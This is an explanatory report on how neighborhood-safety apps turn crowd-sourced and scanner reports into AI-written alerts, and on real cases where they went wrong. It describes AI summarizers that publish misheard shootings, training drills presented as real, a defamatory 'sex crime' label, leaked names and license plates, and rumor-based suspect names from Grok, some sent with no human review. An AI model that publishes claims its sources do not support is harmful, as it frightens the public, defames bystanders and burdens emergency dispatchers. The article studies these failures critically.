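# How AI systems should weigh and verify crowd-sourced safety reports before spreading them

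## How a neighbor's report becomes an AI-written alert

Neighborhood-safety apps are phone services that alert people to nearby crimes, fires, crashes and other dangers. Many of these alerts start with a member of the public who hears a bang or smells smoke and posts about it or calls an emergency number. Such a claim is a crowd-sourced report until somebody checks it. Company staff used to turn these reports into alerts, but increasingly a summarizer does. A summarizer is an AI system that condenses reports, posts or radio traffic into a short text for others to read, sometimes before any person has looked at it.

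### What each service takes in

Citizen started in New York in late 2016 as Vigilante, disappeared from app stores within weeks over safety concerns, and came back in 2017 under its present name, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. It takes in police and fire radio and live video that users shoot at the scene. Citizen tells users in its App Store listing that they may get a crime alert before the police respond.

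For years, people at Citizen screened dispatch calls before they became alerts. Trained technicians listened to the calls and put the police codes into plain English, KQED reported. Analysts, some of them former journalists and first responders, chose the incidents and marked the unconfirmed ones, according to Mother Jones' *It Creates a Culture of Fear* (2019). Prism's *Does the Citizen app reimagine public safety or reenforce fears* (2020) described monitors who threw out minor crimes and medical calls. By August 2025, software wrote and sent the first alert, and staff added context or removed private details afterwards, according to three sources cited in 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*. This conflicts with Citizen's undated statement *Moderating user generated content*, which promises that moderators see every user video and written incident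 before it appears, though the statement may predate the change.

CrimeRadar works only from police and fire radio. Its software transcribes the audio, writes a summary and pins it to a map, and users can play the original recording, according to the App Store listing for TownTalk Labs' *CrimeRadar by TownTalk*. Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* reports that the app posted about 60 incidents in the Longmont, Colorado, area on one Wednesday in February 2026.

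Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, carries both members' posts and alerts from outside partners. Software and other members can flag a member's post, and community moderators then decide whether to remove it, according to Nextdoor's filing with the California attorney general. The partner alerts are separate and appear at the top of the feed, graded green, yellow or red. One partner is samdesk, an AI company that says the alerts have an audience of 100 million neighbors and arrive in seconds. Samdesk draws at least some of its information from public posts elsewhere on the internet, since police in Boulder, Colorado, traced one false alert to an old online post. A stranger's claim can therefore appear on Nextdoor looking like an official notice.

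Ring Neighbors is part of Amazon's doorbell-camera business, but people can use it without a Ring camera. A post has a type, a description, a location and up to five photos or videos, and it goes out as a notification to people whose chosen radius covers the location. Before publishing a post, Ring checks whether it follows the community guidelines, not whether the reported event happened. Members mostly write their own captions, so AI plays a smaller part here than on CrimeRadar, but its part is growing. Consumer Reports found that a new report of a wildfire or a lost dog triggers an automatic scan of nearby Ring cameras unless their owners have switched the feature off. Cameras also now send their owners a sentence describing what they see, according to CNY News' *Ring Cameras Now Describe What They See, Not Just That Motion Happened*, and an owner could paste that sentence into a post.

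In September 2026, Amazon was expanding Ring's neighborhood features to compete with residents' group chats, according to Eastern Eye's *Amazon’s Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups* (2026). Crime alerts have also appeared in the family-tracking app Life360, and police in one Pennsylvania town could not work out how the app made them, according to WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026).

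Police and fire radio, like neighbors' posts, often carries unverified reports from the public. A dispatcher who sends a car to a shooting is often passing on what a caller said a minute earlier, before anyone has gone to look. The scanner "only ever tells half of the story," a Boulder fire spokesperson said in a Colorado Hometown Weekly article that Firehouse republished. A San Francisco police spokesman told KQED that officers do much of their follow-up by cellphone or face to face, so software that listens to the radio picks up the alarming start of an incident but often misses its less alarming outcome.

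A service can follow up with a user who posts a report directly, because that user has an account. It can't reach the 911 caller behind dispatch audio, and the caller's words have already passed through a call-taker and a dispatcher. Some radio traffic doesn't start with a caller and may come from an officer's own observation or a training drill. Acoustic gunshot sensors have also triggered alerts on apps like Citizen, according to *Community Surveillance Apps*, a guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

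### One post on its way to a phone

In an invented case, a woman on Alder Street types at 9:40 on a July evening, "Three loud bangs behind the laundromat around 9:15, maybe fireworks? My neighbor saw a guy in a gray hoodie running." A man around the corner heard the same bangs and called 911. The dispatcher has radioed a patrol car about possible shots at Alder and Fifth and added that the caller saw no weapon. A single service may not do everything that follows, but each step corresponds to a practice that these companies and the reporters who cover them describe.

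At intake, the app attaches an account, a time and a map pin to her words. These details are useful but slightly inaccurate. The recorded time is 9:40, although the bangs came at 9:15, and the pin may be on her house instead of the laundromat. She also has to pick a category. Ring's *Posting in the Neighbors app* lists "Local Questions" and "Safety Incidents" as separate types, and hers is a question about a possible safety incident. If she picks "Safety Incidents", her report will already seem somewhat more certain than she is.

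The radio call, unlike typed text, must be transcribed. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the Athol Daily News that models have had little dispatch audio to learn from, and that codes and muddled sound make recognition even harder. If the software misses one short word, "saw no weapon" becomes "saw weapon." 404 Media reported that Citizen's software has turned a "motor vehicle accident" into a "murder vehicle accident."

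Next, the system extracts a claim, usually by filling in fields for event, place, time, and people. This makes the post searchable and lets software compare it with others, but it is also the step that can lose the most information. If the list of events includes gunfire but not "unexplained bangs," the software has to choose whether to record the bangs as gunfire. There is also no field for the word "maybe," or for the fact that the woman never saw the man in the hoodie and was repeating her neighbor. That last detail is part of the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from, when, and who passed it on. Once the system drops the provenance, no later step can recover it.

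Grouping combines her post with the radio call and a third message, from someone two streets away who read her post and asked whether anyone else had heard shots. This can spare readers three alerts about one event and let one account fill gaps in another. But poor grouping can count a message that only repeats an earlier report as a separate witness account, or combine unrelated reports. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) describes an alert in Columbia, Missouri, that drew on dispatches from several other counties.

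Then the summarizer writes: "Shots fired near Alder and Fifth. Man in gray hoodie seen fleeing." Nearly every word has some basis in the material, but no witness connected the man to the bangs, and "fleeing" adds a motive to what was only running. Ring tries to prevent this sort of leap in its members' posts. Its guidelines permit posts about gunshots or explosions, but a post about a person must describe one of a fixed set of actions, such as theft, trespassing or holding a visible weapon. Running is not on the list, so on a plain reading the post could mention the bangs but not the man. An AI system that merges several sources needs a similar rule at least as much as a neighbor does.

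Amplification means showing a claim to more people, or more prominently, than its author could alone, and it begins when the system chooses an audience. Suppose 1,000 users live within a quarter of a mile of the laundromat. If the system uses a one-mile radius for gunfire instead, the alert covers sixteen times the area and, if users are evenly spread, reaches 16,000 phones.

The push notification reaches those people in time for them to act, but it shortens the report again. According to the article in Firehouse, CrimeRadar's warning that its text is AI-generated and unofficial appears above the summary once a user opens the alert. Someone who only glances at the lock screen may see "shots fired" without the warning.

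At 10:05 officers find burnt firework tubes behind the laundromat, and one of them phones the dispatcher, so nothing goes out over the radio. What happens to the alert now depends on the service. A Neighbors member can delete a post or mark it resolved with an update, but cannot edit it. Citizen has added a feature that shows how incidents end. CrimeRadar automatically takes an incident down when enough users dispute it. But by then people may have copied the alert to Facebook, where none of these tools work.

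### Two ways of being wrong

The Alder Street alert was a false alarm, meaning the event it reported did not happen. The opposite error is a miss, a real event for which no alert went out. A service can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the service had waited for the police, it would not have frightened 16,000 people, but if there had been a real gunman, the same wait would have delayed the alert until after he had left.

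The balance between the two errors depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often this kind of event happens in a given place and time, before considering any report. Say Alder Street hears gunfire on two evenings a year and fireworks on sixty others. An evening with bangs then starts with about a 3 percent chance of gunfire, however sincere the person posting about it is. The post or a second witness can change that figure. A summarizer that ignores the base rate will report a surge in crime every July, when people set off fireworks.

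### The case for the apps

Speed is the companies' main argument, and in some emergencies it is a good one. On Halloween 2017, when a man drove a truck into a crowd in Lower Manhattan and killed eight people, Citizen told more than 6,000 users to stay away, according to KQED. A wildfire can also spread before officials issue a press release. Nextdoor claims more broadly that research shows the first 15 minutes of an emergency are crucial, but its examples are traffic incidents, trauma care and emergency department triage. Professionals act in most of those settings, so the examples do not show that a neighbor is safer for hearing about a possible robbery after two minutes instead of twenty.

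Openness is perhaps the better argument. Citizen's head of operations told KQED that the company wanted to make public safety information accessible, and James Wheaton, who teaches journalism law at Berkeley, agreed that such transparency can be good, given past police misconduct. Scanner radio once gave reporters and curious residents an independent view of police work, but New York's police encrypted their radio in 2024. Haas and Todd Dodge, the police chief in Greenfield, Massachusetts, both have a point. Haas suspects the apps are popular partly because people do not trust officials to tell them what is going on. Dodge answered that his department had nothing to hide but had to protect residents' privacy.

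CU Boulder's *Nextdoor labor* quotes Toby Hopp, a media researcher, as saying that Nextdoor increasingly meets a need that local news outlets met before they closed. When New York City opened an account on Citizen, the app had more than 3 million subscribers in the five boroughs, while the city's own notification system had 1.2 million, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Expands Public Safety Communications With 'NYC Public Safety' Account* (2025). Many alerts are also accurate. CrimeRadar correctly described a roadside fire near Longmont, and in Greenfield it got the substance of a knife incident right but put the time three hours too early.

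The companies have responded to their mistakes. Nextdoor has added extra verification for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires and lets local agencies flag errors on a map. CrimeRadar says it checks addresses and sends sensitive cases, such as those involving children, to a human reviewer.

### The case against them

Hopp also said that newspapers had norms of fairness and verification, however imperfectly they kept them, whereas Nextdoor's business depends on holding attention and selling advertisements. An app can take over a newspaper's audience without doing the fact-checking. Citizen lists police and fire audio clips, which can help users check a report, among the benefits of its paid tier. CrimeRadar, to its credit, invites users in its listing to tap any incident and hear the original audio.

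It is harder to show that the apps cause fear. In the survey by Hopp and his colleagues, Nextdoor users worried more about crime than other people did and were more open to aggressive policing, but the survey could not show whether the worry or the app use came first. The most worried users were those who trusted their neighbors, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People who trust their neighbors take their neighbors' reports seriously, so a bad alert from an AI summarizer may affect the most trusting readers most.

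Alerts can also harm people who never opened the app, including the people the alerts are about. Greenfield's dispatch supervisor told the Athol Daily News that residents who call the police to ask whether an alert is true tie up dispatchers needed for emergency calls. EFF argues that apps built around "suspicious" sights often worsen the biases already present in policing. S.T.O.P. (2025), a New York privacy and civil rights group, condemned the city's arrangement with Citizen on similar grounds and objected that it would also collect users' videos. In 2021, Citizen offered a reward in an alert about an innocent man, and almost a million people saw it.

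Hardly any of this is a reason to have no alerts, and the wildfire case is a strong reason to have some. The remaining question is what the people who build or run a summarizer owe their readers, and the people it describes, before it repeats a stranger's claim. The readers on Alder Street chose to install the app, but the man in the gray hoodie, who may have been running for a bus, has no account and doesn't know that 16,000 phones have just received his description.

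## How AI-written safety alerts have gone wrong

The Alder Street case is invented, but real alerts have gone wrong at nearly every step in it. Police and fire officials exposed most of the known cases in 2025 and 2026. It helps to sort them by where the error entered, because fixing one step does little for the others. In December 2025, CrimeRadar apologized to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and blamed "serious transcription issues," according to The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025). Better transcription would have prevented some false alerts, but others came from audio that the software may well have transcribed correctly.

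### Misheard words

A single wrong word can make a routine call look like a violent crime. In August 2025, Joseph Cox of 404 Media reported that a Citizen alert had described a "murder vehicle accident" instead of a "motor vehicle accident", a phrase dispatchers use all the time. No police department has a category for murder vehicle accidents, so software could have caught the error by comparing the transcript with the local agency's list of call types and holding back anything that didn't match.

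A person would probably have noticed too, but Citizen's staff saw these alerts only after users did. One source told 404 Media that "speed was the name of the game." Citizen had also just laid off more than a dozen unionized employees, and some of the sources suspected AI was part of the reason.

People mishear the radio too. In 2019, when staff still screened Citizen's alerts, the app carried an unconfirmed report that one woman had thrown a brain at another, when she had actually thrown a frame, according to Mother Jones.

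A police officer in Bend, Oregon, accidentally set off a "man down" alarm, which usually means that an officer is badly hurt. The officer was at a "Shop with a Cop" event, a holiday tradition in which police take children toy shopping. CrimeRadar's software misheard the name of the event as "shot with a cop," and the app suggested that someone had shot an officer. Sheila Miller, who manages communications for the Bend police, said this was especially frightening for officers' families, as Tangermann reported in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*.

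The Bend recording is murky, but a listener can make out the real words, according to the Athol Daily News. Someone who replayed the clip could have removed the shooting from the alert. They would still have left in the mistaken "man down" alarm, because it really did go out over the radio. The system would have had to wait until a dispatcher reached the officer to catch that mistake.

On April 27, 2026, Police Chief James Sullivan of Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a cruiser to check whether a person was at Town Hall. An AI summary turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall," and somebody posted it on social media. The police chief in neighboring Athol soon phoned Sullivan about an active shooting.

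CrimeRadar had published a report of the incident. A spokesperson told the Athol Daily News that the report hadn't triggered the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents." That may mean only that the app sent no push notification, but a gunman in a government building ought to meet any definition of high stakes. Software can also easily check a suspected emergency against the size of the response on the radio. Sullivan had asked for one cruiser, whereas a real shooter at Town Hall would have brought officers from several towns and filled the channel.

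CrimeRadar also published a false alert about a school shooter, which it called "a serious mistake," according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message terrifying parents and kids*. The company said it had changed its audio processing and "contextual recognition," so the software probably got the words or meaning of something on the radio wrong. It also promised stricter verification of incidents involving schools and firearms, but a rule that covers only schools would not have helped Orange Town Hall.

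CrimeRadar reported that a firefighter in Boulder, Colorado, had gone to the hospital after a medical emergency, but no Boulder firefighter had been injured that day. The software had apparently transcribed "fire rider" as "firefighter," according to Firehouse. That error was minor, because a fire rider is a firefighter who rides in the ambulance to look after the patient. The more serious error was in the summary, which described the firefighter as the patient and added that "the firefighter's condition was not disclosed." Jamie Barker, the fire department's spokesperson, said the software misheard the audio, summarized it wrongly and then made an assumption.

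A glossary of local radio terms would probably have prevented the Boulder error. Computer scientist Laura Haas told the Athol Daily News that speech recognition suffers "unless somebody has taught the system, very carefully, the vocabulary." Vocabulary and accents both vary from place to place. A volunteer who provides Texas scanner audio online, writing as Enforcer52 in *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, half-jokingly blamed the Texas drawl for the app's errors there.

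### Drills taken as real

On January 30, 2026, firefighters in Frederick, Colorado, held a training exercise that simulated a building fire downtown. Some residents then received an alert about a "commercial blaze." The fire district blamed an AI notification app. CrimeRadar had a post about a fire in downtown Frederick, but a district spokesperson couldn't confirm that CrimeRadar had sent the alert, Firehouse reported. A Facebook commenter in an office in the building quickly calmed people by writing that nothing was going on.

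Firefighters in a drill deliberately talk as they would at a real fire, so a more accurate transcript would only have made the Frederick alert more convincing. But a real building fire normally starts with a dispatcher sending engines to an address on the main channel, while a drill on a training channel may have no such dispatch. Software that looked for a matching dispatch, and held the alert if it found none, could have caught the mistake.

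In Waco, Texas, an app falsely reported that an officer had been injured in a shooting after it merged police training traffic on a back channel with traffic on the main channel, according to KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*. This is the same grouping error as on Alder Street, but worse, because the false alert could combine dramatic details from the exercise with the credibility of the real channel. Keeping each channel's traffic separate until something connected the two, such as a shared address or incident number, would have prevented it. The Waco police did not name the app. They told residents to be careful with alerts marked as AI-generated, but did not tell them to stop using such apps.

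Volunteers who stream scanner audio have noticed the same problem. Writing in *CrimeRadar* on a forum for scanner hobbyists, KD0FEO, a volunteer from Wright County, Minnesota, described two false alerts in one week from channels that fire departments use for training. In Enforcer52's thread, KD0FEO wrote that worried followers had sent messages for almost two hours after an alert. The posts are anonymous, but they closely match what officials described in Frederick.

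Another member of the forum wrote that CrimeRadar had agreed to block certain police channels everywhere and had listened to suggestions about training exercises. The forum's founder also defended the company and said critics had not given it a fair chance to respond. Blocking a channel is a crude but effective check, but it also hides any real emergency on that channel. The Frederick district's own solution, training on a channel the public can't hear, has the same drawback.

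### The wrong time or place

In the fall of 2025, Nextdoor users in Boulder received an alert about an active shooter at a federal facility. Someone copied it to Reddit, worried residents called dispatchers, and police rushed to investigate. There was no shooter, and police traced the alert to an old online post.

An old post can be harder to catch than a misheard word, because everything in it may once have been true. Boulder has had real attacks, including a mass shooting at a King Soopers supermarket in 2021, and people posted about them online as they happened. A system that judges such a post by its wording or author may find nothing wrong, so it has to check when the post first appeared, since a copy or repost can carry today's date. The timing of the 911 calls could also have helped, because people near a real shooting call at once, but in Boulder the reported calls came after the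 alert.

Nextdoor told Firehouse that it regretted the concern and that its alerts pass through a review system "augmented by human oversight as needed." That statement does not make clear whether a person reviewed this alert.

CrimeRadar's false report of a shooting in Columbia, Missouri, was at least partly a location error. On December 9, 2025, the app told users that someone had shot a 17-year-old downtown at 7:13 a.m., according to ABC 17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025). Columbia is in Boone County, but police said the app had drawn on dispatches from Randolph, Jackson and Perry counties and from a "Genevieve County." KBIA noted that Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County but no Genevieve County. Checking each dispatch's county against the county on the map would have stopped the alert before anyone had to judge whether the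 shooting was real.

Neither news report says whether there was a real shooting in one of those other counties. If there was, people there may not have received a warning they needed, while Columbia got a false alarm.

CrimeRadar also reported an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado, that city officials knew nothing about. The audio attached to the alert gave no location. CrimeRadar's address check can't verify an address that nobody has spoken, and an alert whose source gives no location should not be mapped.

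An otherwise accurate alert can still give the wrong time. CrimeRadar's report of the knife incident in Greenfield was off by three hours, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to walk to the shop. Three hours is exactly the difference between Eastern and Pacific time, so the cause may be a time-zone setting. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would be easy to test.

### The wrong label

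A man in Park Rapids, Minnesota, says that CrimeRadar defamed him on May 28, 2026, by listing an "officer assist" dispatch as a "sex crime." The post stayed online for two weeks, according to Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation* (2026). CrimeRadar displays incidents for two weeks, so it apparently did not remove this one early. Officials said police filed no charges, according to a story summarized in Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps*. The man has complained to the state attorney general and says he is now afraid to walk his dog.

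Much of this is still one man's account. If it is right, the software replaced "officer assist", a vague term that names no offense, with a specific and very damaging one. A cautious system would have kept the original term. A label should never be more specific than the words it is based on, and this matters especially for accusations of sexual crimes.

Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025 after a series of false ones, and the BBC had filed a formal complaint the month before, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. The software was summarizing text from news organizations, so there was no static, accent or radio code to misinterpret. So even an alert system with perfect audio would need to check every claim in its summary against the source and delete any that the source doesn't support.

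Some alerts contain accurate details that should never have gone out. 404 Media reported that Citizen's AI alerts exposed people's names and license plates and described crimes in gory detail. Software can search a draft for names and license plates before sending it, which is far easier than working out whether a shooting took place.

### Jokes and rumors taken as reports

The best-known case of users' posts fooling an AI summarizer happened on the social network X, not on a safety app. In April 2024, X was using its chatbot, Grok, to write news headlines from users' posts. After the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game in Sacramento, fans joked that he was throwing bricks, which is slang for bad misses. Grok produced a headline accusing him of vandalizing houses with real bricks.

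The transcription, date and city were all correct in this case. Grok had plenty of posts too, but they were all about the same basketball game. The system would have done better to check whether anyone claimed to have seen a broken window. The headline did little harm because Thompson was famous and the story was absurd. Readers would find it much harder to recognize a similar joke about an unknown man on Alder Street.

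Grok's later errors in breaking news were more serious. CBS News found that in September 2025 Grok had named the wrong person as the suspect in the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December, TechCrunch reported that Grok had given the wrong name for the bystander who disarmed one of the gunmen. Grok later traced the name to viral posts. In both cases, people badly wanted a name before officials had released one, and the name they got came from rumor. AI systems should not publish a name that rests only on users' posts, however many of them repeat it.

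Safety apps that take in public posts, as samdesk does for Nextdoor, have the same weakness. Services that use only police radio don't receive basketball jokes from social media, but a rumor can still reach them if someone believes it and calls 911.

### Alerts that nobody has explained

In early December 2026, residents of Delmont, Pennsylvania, told police about Life360 alerts for robberies, assaults and shots fired. WPXI reported on December 3 that Police Chief Joseph Calabrace called the alerts "fictitious" but could not explain them. The article includes no reply from Life360.

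The chief's statement covers incidents that people reported to his department or that it handled. The alerts could therefore have been invented, or they could have come from real events in another town, old events or misheard calls. Each of these causes would need a different fix. Life360 could identify the cause by tracing one alert back to the recording, post or feed it came from, if the company kept a record of the source.

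Orange also had an unexplained case. On May 11, 2026, two weeks after the Town Hall report, CrimeRadar reported in a summary that a crisis hotline had told authorities about a possible shooting involving a man and a woman near East Main Street. Sullivan searched his department's calls and found no match. In Marion County, Ohio, police said only that a CrimeRadar alert about shots fired in December 2025 was unfounded, according to KBIA.

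By contrast, the Bend error is well understood because outsiders could listen to the audio on CrimeRadar.

### Why these cases give no error rate

CrimeRadar had more than 2 million users by the end of 2025, according to The Shib Daily. Ground News reported that BBC Verify had found false alerts from the app in six states. These figures don't show how often the app is wrong, because nobody knows how many alerts it sent in those states or how many anyone checked.

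The best evidence of how CrimeRadar performs on an ordinary day is the roughly 60 incidents it posted around Longmont on one Wednesday. Besides the roadside fire, they included accurate summaries of medical emergencies and a reported assault, according to Firehouse. The false apartment fire appeared the same day. The article doesn't report that anyone checked all 60 posts, so one known error doesn't establish an error rate of under 2 percent. "Accurate" also means only that the summaries matched the audio, which may itself have been wrong.

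A single accuracy rate for all alerts would not mean much. Enforcer52 complained that CrimeRadar sends alerts about leg pain, vomiting and nosebleeds. If an app sends hundreds of correct alerts about nosebleeds, its overall accuracy can be high even when most of its shooting alerts are wrong.

This can happen even with very good software. In a hypothetical town with 100 ordinary radio calls a day, or 36,500 a year, software that misreports only one in 10,000 of them as a shooting would send between three and four false shooting alerts a year. If the town has one real shooting a year and the app catches it, nearly four out of five of its shooting alerts are false. This explains how the companies can point to many accurate alerts while small-town police chiefs remember mostly bad ones.

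Counting user complaints can't replace checking whether alerts are true. CrimeRadar's spokesperson said the false Town Hall report had drawn no feedback from users or police, so a count based on complaints would treat it as correct. The report has also disappeared from the app, which makes it harder for outsiders to count errors later. The app's rating of 4.9 out of 5, from about 50,000 ratings on TownTalk Labs' App Store page, doesn't measure accuracy either. A user who avoids a street because of a false alert may never learn that it was false, and may give the app five stars for the warning.

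The news coverage is itself biased toward dramatic errors, such as a false report of a gunman at Town Hall rather than of a nosebleed. Nearly all of the cases come from police and fire departments, which usually have the best records but also have an interest in being the public's main source of information. Most importantly, the coverage consists almost entirely of false alarms. Sullivan would have had no reason to call a reporter if an app had failed to mention a real shooting in Orange.

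## Who reports, and who gets reported

A safety app can also miss a real event because nobody reported it, and this limits what a summarizer has to work with.

Bias enters these reports in three ways. People in some neighborhoods post far more than people in others. People who post sometimes call a stranger suspicious for doing something ordinary. And an AI model that processes the post or video can add suspicion that nobody expressed. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, a better posting form may discourage accusations, but it won't bring in more reports from a street where hardly anyone has the app.

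### Who posts

Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022), in *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, used public posts from Ring's Neighbors app to make the first comprehensive map of doorbell-camera use across the continental United States. They collected the posts through the interface that sends data to the app, as Calacci explains in *Corporate surveillance of the commons + Amazon Ring*. The collection covers November 2016 to February 2020 and holds more than 870,000 posts by over 650,000 users, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023).

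The team first used spatial regression to look for characteristics of a county that predict how much its residents use the app. This method estimates how use rises or falls with each characteristic while allowing for similarities between neighboring counties. County figures can't show who is posting, since the users in a mostly poor county could all live in its few rich suburbs. So the team also studied Los Angeles neighborhood by neighborhood, and found that posting rates differed significantly with a neighborhood's racial makeup. Homeowners and people in white neighborhoods surrounded by other white neighborhoods were more likely to post, according to The Markup's *Accidental Spies*.

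The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, matched the same posts to census data on income. It split the neighborhoods of 25 large cities into ten income bands and counted posts per 1,000 residents in 2019. The richest parts of Los Angeles had 3.5 posts per 1,000 residents and the poorest had 0.5. The Markup calls this roughly six times as many, although the rounded rates give seven.

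Los Angeles was one of only four cities, along with Phoenix, Fresno and Houston, where richer neighborhoods posted significantly more. Thirteen cities showed no significant link between income and posting, and in five the poorer neighborhoods posted more. A developer who applied the same income correction everywhere would make some cities' figures less accurate.

The Los Angeles areas with more posts didn't have more crime, at least in police records. Police recorded 8.7 simple assaults per 1,000 people in the poorer areas, against 2.4 in the richest, and The Markup found no significant link between income and car break-ins, a common subject of Neighbors posts. Police records are imperfect because they also depend on people reporting crimes. If residents of poorer areas are less likely to report an assault, the true gap is wider.

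Ernie Arzu, a personal trainer, used to live in a part of South Los Angeles with 93 crimes per 1,000 residents, compared with 60 citywide. The Markup could identify only 12 Neighbors posts from the area. About half were about missing animals, and just one was about suspicious behavior. Arzu once called the police there about young people vandalizing a neighbor's home. Officers arrived five hours later and asked Arzu for ID. Someone treated like this might not bother to report the next crime, though one man's experience can't explain a whole city's posting rates.

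*Lady and the Tramp Nextdoor* (2023) found a similar pattern in about 2.6 million Nextdoor posts from 67,608 neighborhoods in the United States and Britain. Crime-related posting was more common where a neighborhood and its surroundings had higher incomes. Posts there were also more positive in tone, so a generally gloomier mood doesn't seem to explain the extra crime posts.

### What silence hides

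A neighborhood may have few reports because it has few problems or because few people there report them. Report counts alone cannot distinguish the two, a difficulty researchers call the benchmark problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to overcome it for some kinds of incident. They studied requests to city services about things like damaged trees, rather than reports of crime, and used duplicate reports of the same problem, which cities often already keep.

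Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city has good reason to think that the tree is there. The number of other people who then report it indicates how readily people in that area report things. The calculation goes like this:

1. Group all the reports about the same incident, and remove repeat reports from the same caller.
2. Start a clock at the first report, but don't count that report. Every incident in the data has one, so it carries no information about how often people report.
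3. Stop the clock when the city inspects or fixes the problem, or after a fixed limit, which was 100 days in the main New York analysis.
4. Count the later reports that arrive while the clock is running. Add these up across all incidents of the same type and area, and divide by the total time on the clock. The result is the reporting rate, λ.
5. Divide 1 by λ to get the average time between the start of a problem and its first report.

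The reporting rate is λ = ΣM ÷ Σ(e − s), where M is the number of later reports about an incident, s is the time of the first report and e is when the clock stops. The formula assumes that reports follow a Poisson process, so they arrive at a steady average rate and one report doesn't make another more likely. The clock can stop early because many earlier reports led the city to respond quickly, but it must not stop because of a report that is about to come. If it always stopped just before the second report, the count would be zero however eager residents were to report.

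In an invented example, Eastside and Westside each have ten reported fallen branches, tracked for a combined 50 days after their first reports. Eastside residents send 25 later reports, or 0.5 a day per branch, so a branch there waits an average of two days for its first report. Westside residents send only five, or 0.1 a day, so the average wait is ten days. Under the same model, the chance that nobody reports a branch within T days is e^(−λT), where λ is the daily reporting rate per branch. If every branch lies in the street for ten days, Eastside residents report more than 99 percent of them and Westside residents about 63 percent. Westside therefore probably had about 16 fallen branches, although both neighborhoods reported ten.

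The full analysis also accounts for the type of problem, the risk, the size of the tree and the many incidents that never get a second report. In New York, Liu and colleagues estimated that the delay before someone first reports a hazardous tree in poor condition is 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For tree roots damaging a sewer or sidewalk, the estimated delays were 111 and 221 days. People reported problems faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. The researchers also checked their method using storms, because they knew roughly when the trees had come down. Results in Chicago were broadly similar, although some of the demographic links differed.

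These delays matter for any app that waits for several reports before sending an alert. At a steady reporting rate, the third report takes on average three times as long to arrive as the first. An app that required three reports of a hazardous tree would warn people after about 6.6 days in Manhattan and 12.9 days in Queens. Requiring the same number of reports in every neighborhood may seem cautious, but it would add the most delay where people already wait longest.

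For a safety app, the method suits dangers that stay in public view, such as a downed power line or a flooded street, but not gunshots, which are over in seconds. It also fails when people read each other's posts, because their reports are then no longer independent. On Alder Street, the third message came from someone who had read the first, and counting it would make residents seem more likely to report than they are. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could work for 911 calls about events with several independent witnesses.

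A city can also check its residents' reports against its own inspections. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports about 139 kinds of problem with about a million inspections, which covered five kinds. They left out inspections that residents' reports had triggered, since those would have reintroduced the reporting bias. Predictions from both sources together correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection results as predictions from reports alone. They also found that denser, richer, whiter and better-educated areas reported more when conditions were the same.

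The two New York studies' findings on age differ, however. Balachandar and colleagues found more reporting in areas with older residents, while Liu and colleagues found slightly less reporting of street-tree problems in such areas. A correction that works for one kind of problem may therefore be wrong for another.

A safety app has no inspectors to check its reports, but it could compare reports of fires and crashes with fire department or ambulance logs. Crime reports are harder to check this way, because arrest and patrol records partly reflect where police choose to go.

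Under-reporting doesn't affect whether a particular report is true, and any correction for it belongs in the base rate. It is a good reason not to call streets without reports safe, but it doesn't justify inventing alerts for them. A summarizer can accurately write "no reports in the past hour", but "no incidents in the past hour" would be an unchecked claim. A weekly summary that ranks neighborhoods by number of posts is worse, because in a city like Los Angeles the ranking would mostly reflect how inclined residents are to post.

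### Whom people call suspicious

The Markup also obtained more than 200,000 emails that Ring's Neighbors service had sent to Los Angeles police between July 2020 and September 2022. Many were copies of the same 13,053 alerts, since a single alert could go to as many as 60 officers. One detective received 10,651 crime emails in about 18 months, according to The Markup's *Amazon's 'Neighborhood Watch' Might Be Turning Police Officers Into 'Reddit Moderators'*.

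Reporters drew a random sample of 1,000 of these alerts, reviewed each one three times and compared it with California's criminal codes. More than 30 percent described no crime. Theft was the most common subject, at 38 percent, but 16 percent of the alerts were about suspicious behavior and 12 percent about confusing events in the neighborhood. Some described a stranger ringing a doorbell. The sampling error on the 30 percent figure is only about three points either way. The reporters' judgment is a larger source of uncertainty, because they counted people checking car doors as non-criminal, and others might disagree.

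The other 70 percent of the alerts described something that would have been a crime if it had happened, but they weren't necessarily true. The figure also can't represent all Neighbors posts, because Ring had told police that it would forward only those classified as crimes. The most common subject line in the emails was "A Resident Posted a Crime Incident," so a category that a neighbor picked from a menu could look like a reported crime to the detective who received it.

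The Markup quotes a 2018 post from the Sun Valley area of Los Angeles titled "Hispanic man with sleeping bag." The writer had found a man in his 20s by the driveway and told him to leave. The man said he had been hiking and used the sleeping bag to sit on. The writer told him that he "doesn't belong here." A neighbor followed the man down the street, yet the post ends by asking readers to be careful.

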